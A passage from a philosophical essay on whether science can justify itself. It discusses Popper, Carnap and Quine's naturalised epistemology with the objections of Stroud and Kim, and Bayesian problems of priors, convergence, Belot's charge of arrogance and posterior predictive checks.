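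Popper's preference for bold theories makes them even less suitable as guides to action. The claim that a compass needle will turn by exactly forty degrees runs a greater risk of refutation than the claim that it will turn, and for the same reason it can't be more probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Volker Gadenne, who shared much of Popper's outlook, responded by separating how much a theory says from how well tests have corroborated it, so that people would have some ground for acting on the better corroborated theory. Alan Musgrave proposed that surviving criticism justifies believing a theory but doesn't justify the claim that the theory is true, though it is hard to see how it could be a reason for the belief without being any reason to think the theory true.

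Miller, by contrast, argued that people never have good reasons for a theory, only reasons against it, so the question to ask about a theory is "Why not?" This position is consistent, but the driver could ask "Why not?" of both theories about the bridge and find nothing against either.

The encyclopedia itself argues more practically that people can act on a theory without first becoming confident in it. They use it because it promises more than its rivals, try to anticipate what could go wrong and prepare to change course. The encyclopedia's example is nuclear power, which people have adopted despite the risks. This is sensible advice, but people can't prepare for every danger, and they need some idea of which dangers are likely before they can decide which deserve attention.

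Popper admitted in 1974 that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in his view, meaning the idea that past results can support expectations about the future. If surviving severe tests gives a theory even a little support, the driver has some reason to cross the bridge. Someone can then ask why she expects theories that have survived such tests to keep surviving them. She will probably cite the record of earlier bridges and what engineers know about steel, in which case she is relying on science to defend her trust in science.

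## How does Quine judge science from inside science?

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) thought that people have to rely on science when they examine science, because they have no standpoint outside it, and that doing so is legitimate. He developed this view largely by arguing with Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German philosopher whom he called his greatest teacher. Carnap believed that people can step back from a whole way of talking about the world and ask whether to adopt it, but that the answer is neither true nor false.

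### Carnap's two kinds of question

To talk about a new kind of thing, people need words for it and rules for using those words. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) calls such a system of words and rules a linguistic framework. The framework for numbers, for example, contains numerals, the general term "number" and the rules of arithmetic. A linguistic framework is narrower than what Popper and Kuhn meant by a framework, because it doesn't include everything its speakers believe and expect.

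People who have adopted a framework can ask internal questions, which they answer by following its rules. They find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk by looking, and whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred by calculating. External questions are about the framework as a whole, such as whether numbers really exist or whether the world of physical things is real. Carnap thought these only look like questions of fact. When scientists call something real, they mean it fits among other things at some place and time, and it makes no sense to ask this about the whole system of things. He imagined one philosopher who says numbers are real and another who denies it, and could not think of any evidence that both would regard as relevant.

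According to Carnap, the only remaining question is the practical one of whether to use the framework, which people can answer by considering how simple, efficient and fruitful it is for their purposes. If he is right, the regress of perspectives stops quite early. Someone who asks whether their whole way of talking about physical things is correct hasn't asked a question with a true or false answer, so they don't need a higher standpoint to answer it.

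But she does need to know whether the framework works well, and Carnap agreed that this is a matter of fact. He suggested that if investigators confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance, physicists might do well to switch from three dimensions of space to four.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Carnap needed a sharp line between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic sentences, which state facts about the world. Someone who gives up "All bachelors are unmarried" has changed her language, whereas someone who gives up "Some bachelors are over six feet tall" has changed her mind about bachelors. The line is much harder to draw for "Force equals mass times acceleration". It looks like a definition of force, but physicists could have reasons to drop it, of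 the same sort that lead them to drop any other part of a theory. Quine thought that examples like this undermine the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences.

Quine based this argument on holism, the view that most sentences have consequences for observation only in combination with others. Observation therefore seldom settles whether scientists should keep or reject a single sentence. They also have to consider how simple and effective their theory would be with the sentence and without it. Carnap had reserved these same considerations for choosing a language. He accepted holism, but Quine thought he had not accepted all its consequences.

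Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, connected the dispute over analytic sentences with the dispute over what exists. He pointed out that "Are there numbers?" looks like a question about a whole framework only if the language has a separate style of variable for numbers. If it uses the same variables for everything, the question has the same form as "Are there wombats?" Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. Ebbs (2019), in *Carnap on Analyticity and Existence*, defends Quine's reading but explains how Carnap could do without the separate variables by stipulating that certain further sentences are analytic. That brings the dispute back to whether a decision about language can exempt a sentence from evidence.

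Carnap could still reply, as he wrote, that the efficiency of talking about physical things makes it advisable to talk that way but isn't evidence that they are real. Quine could answer that physicists accept molecules for much the same reasons, and nobody treats talk of molecules as merely advisable. This answer seems right as a description of science, but it leaves open why a simple and efficient theory should be true.

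### The ship at sea

Quine's favourite picture of inquiry came from Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They have no dry dock, so they must stand on some planks while they replace others, and though they may eventually replace every plank, they can never replace them all at once.

In *Working from Within*, Verhaegh prints a note from 1944 in which Quine contrasts this picture with Archimedes' claim that he could move the world if someone gave him a place to stand. Quine understood why philosophers wanted a similar place outside the beliefs they were studying, but he wrote that "there is no such cosmic exile". A philosopher who examines the concepts of science and common sense has to use some concepts to do it, and those need examining as much as any others.

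The picture doesn't explain why anyone should start from science. Verhaegh, in *Boarding Neurath's Boat*, separates two claims that Quine combined under the name "naturalism". One is that nobody has a standpoint independent of science, and the other is that people should begin by accepting the best scientific theories and methods they have inherited. A sceptic could consistently agree with the first and reject the second.

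Quine supported the second partly by using "science" broadly, to include psychology, economics and history. He regarded science as common sense made more careful. He therefore advised starting with what one already believes and giving most weight to the best-tested parts. He also argued that information about the world reaches people only through their senses, and that science is the best attempt to make sense of that information. When someone asked how he knew this about the senses, he said that scientists had discovered it and might one day discover otherwise. Quine openly accepted this epistemic circularity.

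If an astrologer said that she too was rebuilding her ship at sea, Quine could point to her predictions that fail, as one would with the crystal-ball gazer. He could do this because she relies on her senses as well as her charts.

### Why not lay a foundation first?

Many philosophers had hoped for a first philosophy, an inquiry prior to science that would justify science without relying on it. Descartes looked for its starting points in reason, and later empiricists in sense experience. In his 1969 essay "Epistemology Naturalized", Quine seems to reject the empiricist project only because every attempt at it had failed.

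Quine divided the project into two tasks. One was to deduce truths about the world from reports of experience. David Hume showed in the eighteenth century that this is impossible, since past observations don't imply any fact about tomorrow. Quine saw no prospect of improvement, and wrote that "the Humean predicament is the human predicament". The other task was to translate statements about physical things into statements about experience. Success would at least have shown exactly what scientists are claiming, in terms of what anyone might see or feel.

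Carnap made the most serious attempt at a translation in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (*The Logical Structure of the World*, 1928), where he tried to construct the whole physical world out of experiences using modern logic. According to *Quine's Argument from Despair* (Verhaegh, 2014), the attempt broke down when Carnap had to assign the colours in a person's two-dimensional field of vision to points in three-dimensional space. He needed a translation of sentences of the form "Colour *q* is at place *x*, *y*, *z* at time *t*", but he gave only a list of conditions that the assignment of colours as a whole should satisfy as far as possible.

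He could not do better because people sometimes see colours that aren't there. Suppose a woman sees a green spot on a white wall. If it stays put when she looks away and back, it is probably paint, and if it moves with her gaze, it is probably an afterimage. She can't tell which from the original experience alone. Whether that point on the wall is green depends on how the experience fits with all her others, including ones she hasn't had yet, and no definition can list those in advance.

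By the mid-1930s Carnap had given up strict translation for looser connections between theory and observation. Quine replied that a looser reconstruction had no advantage over psychology. If philosophers could not derive science from experience, he argued, they might as well study how people actually get from experience to science.

This argument from past failure has a weakness, because someone can agree that nobody will ever find a certain foundation and still hope for a modest one. Verhaegh reports that Jaegwon Kim and Harvey Siegel both made this objection. Kim pointed out that a philosopher could require only that basic beliefs have some initial credibility. The argument also seems to imply that the sceptic was right and that philosophers have merely grown tired of trying to answer him.

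Verhaegh finds a better argument in what Quine wrote before and after the 1969 essay. On this reading, the empiricists had no foundation to build on, because their idea of bare sensations, or "sense data", came from beliefs about the physical world. They had assumed that a person could describe sense data without using any such beliefs. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, for example, thought that people see only in two dimensions and have to work out depth. Quine thought that Berkeley got this idea from knowing that the surface of the eye is two-dimensional, not from attending to his experience. People ordinarily see depth directly, which is why painters need training to put a scene on a flat canvas.

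Quine also distinguished two ways of using a sentence such as "Red patch now". A small child may produce it as a single unstructured sound, which her parents have trained her to make when she sees something red. This use involves no theory, but the sound is no more use as a premise than a cry of pain, because the child isn't yet referring to anything. An adult uses it as a sentence made of words. She can work out what follows from it and take it back if she learns that the lighting was odd, but only because the same words occur in the rest of what she believes. So neither use provides a foundation that is independent of theory.

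This argument is stronger but needs a more controversial premise. The failure of Carnap's translation requires only that theoretical sentences be tested against observation in groups, while the argument about "Red patch now" requires that even simple observation reports get their meaning from a whole theory. A critic could reply that how someone learned a word doesn't determine what sentences containing it depend on. A child who learned to count with apples doesn't have to believe in apples to trust arithmetic. Perhaps an adult who learned the word "red" from tomatoes can use it to report how things look to her, even while she doubts that there are any tomatoes. Quine would deny that the word keeps its meaning when she uses it so far outside its usual context, but he hasn't shown that it loses all its meaning.

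Both arguments are about foundations in experience. Against Descartes and other rationalists, Quine asked why a self-evident axiom must be true, when its self-evidence might only mean that people can't help believing it. Around 1900, for example, mathematicians found that some principles about sets that had seemed self-evident led to contradictions.

### Choosing which belief to give up

If nobody can lay foundations first, it matters a great deal how people choose which beliefs to revise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine described the testing of theories much as Popper did. When a prediction fails, something has to change, and the history of astronomy offers a clear example of how people choose what to change.

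1. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers calculated the path of Uranus from Newton's laws, the positions and masses of the known bodies in the solar system, and the assumption that no other large body was pulling on it.
2. Through their telescopes they saw Uranus drift away from that path.
3. They could not consistently keep the laws, the list of planets, the calculations and the telescope reports. Logic told them that something had to go, but not which.
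4. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's laws and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the place Le Verrier had given.

Quine thought that two considerations usually guide such a choice: conservatism, which means disturbing as few existing beliefs as possible, and the simplicity of the resulting theory. Both favoured a new planet over a new law of gravity. Le Verrier later tried the same solution when Mercury strayed from its predicted path. He proposed a planet even closer to the sun, which he called Vulcan, but nobody could confirm that it existed. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion by replacing Newton's theory of gravity. This change was far from conservative, but his theory was simple in its principles and needed no invisible planet.

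In Quine's view, no belief is safe from this process, not even "2 + 2 = 4". He thought people feel certain of arithmetic because nearly every other branch of knowledge uses it. Giving it up would mean rebuilding almost the whole ship, and nobody can imagine the new one in any detail. This explains why experience seems unable to refute arithmetic, without supposing that people know arithmetic from some special standpoint.

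The same account helps the driver. Popper could give her no reason to expect the bridge to survive past noon, but Quine lets her use everything else she believes about steel and lorries. A theory on which bridges behave differently after noon would complicate those beliefs for no benefit.

She can still ask why simple theories should be more likely to be true. Like Yudkowsky, Quine appealed to natural selection, which favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity matched the way things happen, but he conceded that using this to justify induction would be circular. Conservatism, the preference for changing as few beliefs as possible, is also open to doubt, since it preserves old mistakes as well as old truths. Cardinal Bellarmine followed it when he kept his belief that the Sun goes around the Earth.

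### Ontological relativity

Quine argued that even if the sailors had finished and every sentence they accepted were true, nothing would settle which things their words stood for. He presented this idea, which he called ontological relativity, in lectures in 1968. Ontology is the study of what there is.

Quine's argument uses a proxy function, a rule that assigns each thing exactly one stand-in and never gives two things the same one. The stand-in for any physical object *x*, written *f*(*x*), is the whole physical universe except *x*. The universe itself and nonphysical things, such as numbers, can be their own stand-ins. Quine then uses these stand-ins to reinterpret the language.

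1. Each name stands for the stand-in of the thing it used to stand for. "Fido" used to stand for a certain dog, and now stands for everything except that dog.
2. Each predicate applies to the stand-ins of the things it used to apply to. "Barks" now applies to anything that is the rest of the universe apart from something that barks.
3. Words for relations change in the same way. "Is heavier than" now holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) whenever *a* is heavier than *b*.

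Take the sentence "Fido barks". On the usual reading it is true if the dog is among the things that bark. On the new reading it is true if *f*(Fido) is among the stand-ins of things that bark, and that is so in exactly the same circumstances. For any name *a* and predicate *P*, with *P*\* for the reinterpreted predicate,

*P*(*a*) is true if and only if *P*\*(*f*(*a*)) is true.

"The bridge is heavier than Fido" also stays true. It now compares the universe without the bridge to the universe without Fido. The first weighs less, but "is heavier than" now means "is lighter than". Sentences with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Every dog barks" keeps its truth value because any silent dog has one stand-in, which is a counterexample to the new reading just as the dog was to the old one. So every sentence keeps its truth value.

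Observation doesn't help either, since people will still say "There's Fido" on the same occasions as before. Someone might point at the dog and insist that she means *that*, but an interpreter can assign "that" a stand-in too. She might say that "Fido" stands for whatever animal caused people to start using the name, but the interpreter can then reinterpret "animal" and "caused" as well.

Quine concluded that it makes no sense to say what a theory is about except by interpreting it in some other language. Suppose a woman wonders whether her neighbour's word "Fido" stands for a dog or for everything except the dog. She can translate it into her own language and answer that it stands for a dog. But if someone asks what *her* word "dog" stands for, she needs a further background language to answer, and then another to say what the words of that language stand for. The series resembles the hierarchy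 of languages that the logician Alfred Tarski had introduced for talking about truth.

Quine compared asking what a word refers to with asking where something is. A person can say where a house is only in relation to other things, and someone could then ask where those are, but in practice she stops at landmarks everyone knows. Speakers likewise stop at the language they grew up with and take its words at face value. In that language, "Fido" stands for Fido, and they have nothing further to find out.

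This ends the series without justifying the place where it ends. "'Fido' stands for Fido" would be true however anyone reinterpreted her language, so its truth doesn't show that she has the right interpretation. Quine would say that "the right interpretation" has no meaning beyond this. The American philosopher David Lewis disagreed, arguing that some things are naturally better candidates for words to stand for, and that a dog is a much better candidate than the universe with a dog-shaped hole in it. Lewis's answer fits what most people think, but a follower of Quine will want to know what feature of the world makes words attach to the natural candidates.

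Ontological relativity does little to support relativism about truth, because no sentence changes from true to false when the interpretation changes. Two astronomers can still compare their predictions for Uranus, but if Quine is right, they can't step outside all language and compare their words with the things themselves.

### Stroud's objection

Quine proposed to replace first philosophy with naturalised epistemology, the study of knowledge as part of empirical science. It studies how human animals, who receive rather little through the senses, mostly light on the eyes and vibrations in the ears, end up talking about planets and molecules. Quine called the sensory stimulation a "meager input" and the talk a "torrential output". He concentrated on how children learn language, beginning with sentences like "It's raining", which people accept or reject on the spot according to what is stimulating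 their senses. He thought the steps that take a child from these sentences to theoretical talk are also the steps by which observation supports theory.

Quine argued that people may use science to deal with the sceptic's doubts because those doubts come from science in the first place. People worry about their senses because they have learned that a straight stick looks bent in water, and they call this an illusion only because they already believe that the stick is really straight. This was his reply to the objection that turning to psychology seems to change the subject, since a sceptic who doubts all of science will hardly accept a psychological answer.

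Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, shows that this doesn't follow. A sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that science is true, notice that according to science the senses supply far too little to establish its truth, and conclude that nobody knows whether science is true. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which someone accepts a claim in order to refute it. Quine had admitted that the sceptic may argue this way. But someone who has reached that conclusion can't then use science to escape it.

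Stroud's main objection is about what happens when a scientist applies Quine's account to herself. Suppose she is studying a man who says there is a tree in front of him. She can see the tree, so she can explain how it led him to a true belief. To explain his knowledge, she has to connect his belief with the fact, and for that she needs her own access to the fact. Knowing that his belief is true and why he holds it would not be enough. Stroud imagines someone who becomes convinced, without counting, that a jar holds exactly 1,417 beans. The experimenter put 1,417 beans in the jar and knows what convinced him, but she cannot explain how he got it right, because he was only lucky.

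Quine asks her to recognise that she is in the man's position. Like his, all her beliefs about the physical world are "posits", assumptions that go far beyond her sensory input. She now has no separate access to the tree, because looking again gives her only a little more input and another posit. Even her belief that she has eyes is a posit. Stroud compares her to someone alone in total darkness who hears a voice say "There is a tree". She can't tell whether the voice is expressing knowledge, so she can't explain how knowledge is possible.

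Quine replied that the sceptic is overreacting. Experience could give people good reason to doubt science if scientific predictions began to fail and predictions based on dreams began to succeed. But that hasn't happened, and if it did, people would be giving up science for scientific reasons. Stroud thinks this misses the point, because the sceptic is claiming that sensory input fits countless hypotheses equally well, not predicting that science will fail. That claim was as true in the 1630s, when Descartes was writing, as it is now.

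Verhaegh defends Quine by pointing out that the division between input and belief is itself part of science, so the sceptic can't treat the input as secure while rejecting the rest of science. This is a good reply to someone who claims to start from pure sensations, but a weaker one to a sceptic who starts from the whole of science and argues that it undermines itself.

But that sceptic must also assume that if a belief goes beyond a person's evidence, she doesn't know it to be true unless she can rule out every rival hypothesis. This assumption isn't a finding of physiology, and Quine was free to reject it. He called physical objects posits because sensory evidence doesn't logically imply them, but he thought they were real. The scientist can therefore check whether there is a tree by the usual methods and say that she has found out. Stroud seems to be right that she can't do this for all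 her beliefs at once and get an independent guarantee. But Alston's comparison with ropes had already suggested that nobody can get such a guarantee, and Quine had stopped asking for one.

They also disagreed about whether the world could differ from a theory that agreed with every possible observation, past and future. Quine held that there would be no sense in which it could. Stroud's sceptic thinks the world could be entirely different, for instance if all of life were a dream. Most people would probably side with the sceptic that this is possible, even if they agree with Quine that the possibility gives them no reason to expect it.

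### Kim's objection

Stroud also objected that if the input is just light striking an eye, it makes no sense to call it too little evidence for something. Light striking an eye is an event that causes other events, and only information or statements can be evidence. Quine agreed that the stimulation of nerves doesn't justify anything, since people are not normally aware of it. He therefore needed to say where justification comes in.

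In a 1988 essay, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that Quine had no room for evaluating beliefs. Epistemologists had always asked what people ought to believe. Kim complained that Quine replaced this question with "a purely descriptive, causal-nomological science of human cognition", which states only the causes and laws of belief. A psychologist could describe how some people came to believe in Neptune and others in horoscopes, but she could not tell from that description alone which of them had reasoned well.

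Quine said that he had never meant to give up norms. The discovery that information reaches people only through their senses gives them a reason to distrust soothsayers and telepaths. In a 1986 reply to the philosopher Morton White, he called the normative part of epistemology a branch of engineering that aims to find the truth or, more cautiously, to predict. An engineer who wants a bridge to stand learns from physics what she ought to do, and someone who wants to predict well can learn from science in the same way. The gamblers who bet on black after a run of reds ought to drop their rule because it predicts badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise argues that Quine had a standard of justification, which was whether a hypothesis leads to successful predictions.

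This answers the charge that Quine could only describe, because it gives him norms of the form "if you want to predict well, do this", which are more informative than a general instruction to follow the evidence. These norms apply to nearly everyone, because even people who don't care about science want to know whether a bridge will hold. But they have less force against someone with a different aim, such as a creationist who values agreement with scripture above everything else. If Quine showed that the creationist's method predicts badly, the creationist could reply that prediction wasn't his aim.

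Kim also argued that describing beliefs depends on norms. To say what a person believes, a psychologist has to treat the person as broadly reasonable, much as Davidson's interpreter has to assume that strangers are mostly right. If so, an account of belief that left out all questions of good reasoning could not identify the beliefs. Quine might accept this and say that interpreters also use the standards they already have.

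Unlike engineering, Quine's account has no way to calculate trade-offs. An engineer can calculate how much strength a beam gains from each extra centimetre of steel. Quine told people to value both simplicity and conservatism, but he gave them no way to calculate how much of one to give up for the other. In 1900, two careful astronomers could have agreed on every observation of Mercury, and one might have kept looking for Vulcan while the other began to doubt Newton. They could not have used Quine's principles to work out how confident either should be.

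## Can a Bayesian test her own starting assumptions?

Unlike Quine, Bayesian epistemologists can offer the two astronomers a way to calculate how confident each should be. They hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and that she revises them by a fixed rule when she learns something. The calculations about the witness and the thermometer followed this rule, but each began with credences that the example supplied. Someone evaluating her whole outlook will ask where her starting credences come from and whether anything could show that they were bad.

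Suppose a woman buys a coin from a maker of trick coins. She believes he makes only two kinds, one with a 0.2 chance of landing heads and one with a 0.7 chance, and she thinks hers is equally likely to be either. These credences are her prior, the credences she holds before taking in a given body of evidence. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, so when a toss lands heads, the likelihoods of the two hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.7.

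After the toss she conditionalises. Her new credence in each hypothesis is the credence she used to have in it on the supposition that the coin would land heads. The rule is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods.

Her odds for the 0.7 coin start at 1 to 1. After one head they rise to 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5 to 1, a credence of about 0.78. If the next toss lands tails, she multiplies by 0.3 / 0.8 and the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1.

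These figures only compare the two hypotheses with each other. The hypothesis that the coin is fair started with a credence of 0, and conditionalising can never raise a credence of 0. So updating this way doesn't test the woman's assumptions about how to divide her credence among the hypotheses and which hypotheses to include.

### Does the evidence fix one rational prior?

Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, held that any prior is rational if it obeys the laws of probability. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, illustrates the problem with this view using a man called Ira, whom subjective Bayesians have to call rational. Ira starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. If he conditionalises, he must remain certain whatever he learns, provided it is logically consistent with that belief. He may also have a prior on which each green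 emerald he sees makes him less confident that the next will be green, much like Yudkowsky's imaginary beings.

Some philosophers go to the opposite extreme and accept uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in each claim rational. Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes allows several. Roger White argued against them in 2005. If the evidence at a trial permits a juror either to believe or to disbelieve that the defendant is guilty, he argued, she could take a pill that gives her one of these beliefs at random. Her belief would be rational either way, so she seems to have no reason to think about the evidence. Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that the juror has standards for weighing evidence and regards them as a good guide to the truth, so she has a reason to use them instead of the pill. This reply seems right, but it explains only why the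 juror should trust her standards when she judges from her own standpoint.

A defender of uniqueness has to say which prior is the right one, and Beddor reviews the usual proposals. One is to reserve certainty for necessary truths, but Ira could comply and still have a credence of 0.99 that the moon is made of cheese. Another is to match one's credence in an event to one's best estimate of its objective chance, but that doesn't do much to rule out Ira's belief either.

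The most ambitious proposal is the principle of indifference, under which people should divide their credence equally among the possibilities consistent with their evidence. But the result depends on what they count as a possibility. Suppose someone has seen ten emeralds, all green, and wonders whether the eleventh is green too.

- If she began with equal credence in every possible sequence of green and non-green emeralds, then half of the sequences that fit what she has seen continue with a green one. Her credence is 1/2, just as it was before she saw any.
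- If she began with equal credence in every possible proportion of green emeralds, a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century gives (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.92.

Both starting points are indifferent, but if she begins with the first, she can never learn from experience. Beddor regards this scepticism as a deeper problem for the principle than its dependence on how people divide up the possibilities. There may still be one correct prior that nobody has managed to describe. Permissivists could say that the choice of prior matters little, because people who begin with different priors will agree once they have seen enough evidence.

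### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Several mathematical theorems seem to support this hope. The American mathematician Joseph Doob published the best known one around 1950. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) presents it as applying to a reasoner who sees an endless series of observations one by one and meets three conditions.

1. Her credences are countably additive. This means that if she lists mutually exclusive possibilities, even infinitely many, her credence that one of them is true is the sum of her credences in each.
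2. The whole endless series of observations would settle the hypothesis she is interested in. Tossing a coin for ever might settle its chance of landing heads, but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.
3. She conditionalises on each observation.

Write *P* for her prior and *H* for the hypothesis. Doob's theorem then implies that

*P*(her credence in *H* approaches 1 if *H* is true and 0 if *H* is false) = 1.

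David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two people who have countably additive credences, agree on which events have probability 0, and conditionalise on the same observations. Each can be certain that their predictions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their credences about future observations will shrink towards 0.

The last condition is easy to break. Suppose the trick coin is actually fair, and the woman's neighbour was sure of this from the start. He is certain that half of the tosses will land heads in the long run, which she gives probability 0. They can watch the same tosses forever without agreeing about the next one, because his credence in heads will stay at 0.5 while hers approaches 0.7.

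A more basic limitation of Doob's theorem is that the probability of 1 is calculated from the reasoner's own prior, whose quality was in doubt. Ira can also be certain of reaching the truth if his credences are countably additive. Because good and bad priors both produce this certainty, it is no more informative than the answer of the witness who would have called himself honest either way.

A stronger result holds for some simple problems, in which a process has finitely many possible outcomes, their chances never change, and each trial is independent of the others. In 1963 David Freedman proved that a reasoner facing such a problem will converge on the true chances with probability 1 if and only if her prior gives some credence to every range of values around them, however narrow. Had the woman spread her credence over all the chances from 0 to 1, she would have discovered that her coin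 was fair. This guarantee depends on the coin's real chances rather than on her own opinion of whether she will succeed, though she still has to be right that the chances are constant and the tosses independent.

With infinitely many possible outcomes, even an inclusive prior may not lead a reasoner to the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reports that Freedman showed that for any true hypothesis and any false one, some prior gives credence to every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis but still leads the reasoner to the false one.

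### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot's "Bayesian Orgulity", whose title uses an old word for pride, argues that Bayesians must be certain of success even at tasks where failure is, in one mathematical sense, the normal result. In his main example, a reasoner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it has some property, such as eventually repeating the same block for ever. No finite number of digits can settle this. Belot calls her open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would put her credence that the sequence has the property at one half or more, and others would put it below one half.

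An open-minded reasoner is easy to torment.

1. Show her digits that raise her credence to at least one half.
2. Continue with digits that bring it below one half.
3. Go back to step 1 and carry on for ever.

We can construct data sequences on which an open-minded Bayesian, one whose mind further data could always change, will never settle on an answer. Hilary Putnam had used a similar construction against Carnap's theory of induction. A Bayesian who isn't open-minded does no better, because at some point she makes up her mind irrevocably, and some of the sequences consistent with what she has seen so far will prove her wrong. So every prior fails on infinitely many sequences.

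The sequences on which an open-minded reasoner fails are also "typical" in a sense that Belot takes from topology. Suppose two players take turns adding a block of digits, of any finite length, to a growing sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can ensure that the resulting infinite sequence belongs to it, whatever the first player does. The second player can do this for the sequences on which the reasoner fails by using each turn to push her credence up and then down again.

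Belot objects that a Bayesian has to give probability 0 to the sequences on which she fails. He doesn't blame her for failing, because every other method fails in the same way. She may examine several priors, see that each fails on a large set of sequences, and pick the one she likes best. But once she has adopted it, she can't coherently think there is any chance that it will fail.

Belot uses the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion to argue that she shouldn't dismiss those sequences as far-fetched, as she might dismiss the possibility that all of life is a dream. An astronomer could record, every second, which of two points on the moon's surface is nearer to Saturn's centre, and wonder whether the record will ever start repeating. The astronomer might reasonably think that no finite record could settle this, and open-mindedness requires no more than that.

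Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, replied that a Bayesian can allow for her own failure by giving up countable additivity. De Finetti had already argued against countable additivity with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. If the lottery is fair, every ticket has the same probability of winning. That probability can't be above 0, since infinitely many equal positive amounts would add up to more than 1. But if it is 0, countable additivity implies that the probability of any ticket winning is also 0. De Finetti thought it could be reasonable to regard such a lottery as fair, so he rejected countable additivity. Without it, Doob's theorem no longer holds in general, and Elga described a reasoner who gives positive probability to her own failure.

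How much this achieves depends on what Belot was asking for. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Jessica Cisewski, Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues took him to require that reasoners never be certain that a topologically typical event will fail to happen. They showed that this standard has strange results, such as forbidding anyone to think a coin is fair. Someone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at one half, but in a topologically typical sequence of tosses it never settles and keeps swinging between values close to 0 and values close to 1.

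Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, respond that Belot needs only the weaker premise that such modesty is sometimes permissible. Given that premise, Elga's reply meets the charge, and they extend it by proving that infinitely many sets of credences give positive probability to every typical set of sequences on which they fail. They are also sympathetic to the blunter reply that topology has nothing to do with how confident anyone should be. That reply is attractive because the two-player game describes what a malicious opponent could do, and most of nature isn't an opponent.

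Gong and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2018 paper, deny that the credences Elga recommends are modest. They call a reasoner's credences "deceptive" when those credences approach certainty in something false. In Elga's example, the reasoner is sure beforehand that her credences about whether the proportion of 1s settles at 0.9 will deceive her. Yet when her credence approaches 1 or 0, she acts on it exactly as she would if she hadn't expected to be deceived, because her current credence already takes account of everything she knows. This objection seems strong, because a doubt that can't affect any later decision is a poor substitute for being ready to reconsider.

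### When the truth is missing from the model

Nobody will ever see one of Belot's endless sequences, but a reasoner can go badly wrong within a hundred tosses. Suppose the woman tosses her coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. Each head multiplies her odds for the 0.7 coin by 3.5 and each tail multiplies them by 0.375, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 1.3125. After fifty such pairs the odds are

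1.3125⁵⁰ ≈ 803,000 to 1.

She is now almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.7. But a coin with that chance would usually land heads about 70 times in 100. The probability that it would land heads 50 times or fewer is 0.000022, or about 2 in 100,000. The result fits her hypothesis very badly, and she believes that hypothesis only because the result fits the other one far worse.

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain that updating generally behaves this way when every hypothesis is false. Credence concentrates on the hypotheses that give the data the highest probability, which may or may not be close to the truth in the respects that matter. Credence may also never settle. If the woman's two hypotheses had been 0.3 and 0.7 and the coin was fair, her odds would depend only on how far heads or tails was ahead. A lead of ten heads would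 give odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 for 0.7, and a lead of ten tails would give the same odds for 0.3. A fair coin will produce both leads again and again, so she would repeatedly become almost certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other.

Statisticians can catch such mistakes with a posterior predictive check. For the coin it works like this.

1. The woman updates her prior on the 100 tosses.
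2. She uses a computer to simulate many new sets of 100 tosses, picking a hypothesis for each set according to her updated credences.
3. She chooses some feature of the data, such as the number of heads, and compares the real tosses with the simulated ones.
4. If hardly any simulated set is as extreme as the real one, she concludes that something is wrong with her model, which includes both her hypotheses and her prior.

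Nearly all her simulated sets would have between 60 and 80 heads, so her actual result of 50 would stand out. She would know that her assumptions were faulty even if she had never considered that the coin might be fair.

Gelman and Shalizi argue that checks like this lie outside Bayesian confirmation theory, in which scientists learn by raising and lowering the probabilities of hypotheses. For example, in their own research on American elections, they and their colleagues first used a model in which higher income raised a person's chance of voting Republican by the same amount in every state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state and found a much bigger gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

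Gelman and Shalizi reject the obvious Bayesian response, which is to start with a prior that covers every possibility. They argue that nobody can write one down, and that in their experience there are always further models they hadn't thought of. They also point out an odd consequence for scientific revolutions. If physicists give Einstein's theory a positive probability today and have only ever conditionalised, they must have given it a positive probability before anyone had stated it.

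For the same reason, Gelman and Shalizi don't regard a prior as a record of what a statistician believes. Most statisticians think their models are false, so a prior that recorded their beliefs would give the whole set of hypotheses a probability of 0. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as one more assumption, which statisticians can test by its consequences, much as Popper wanted scientists to test theories. On this view, a Bayesian can test her starting assumptions, but she has to stop conditionalising while she does.

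### Bringing the check inside

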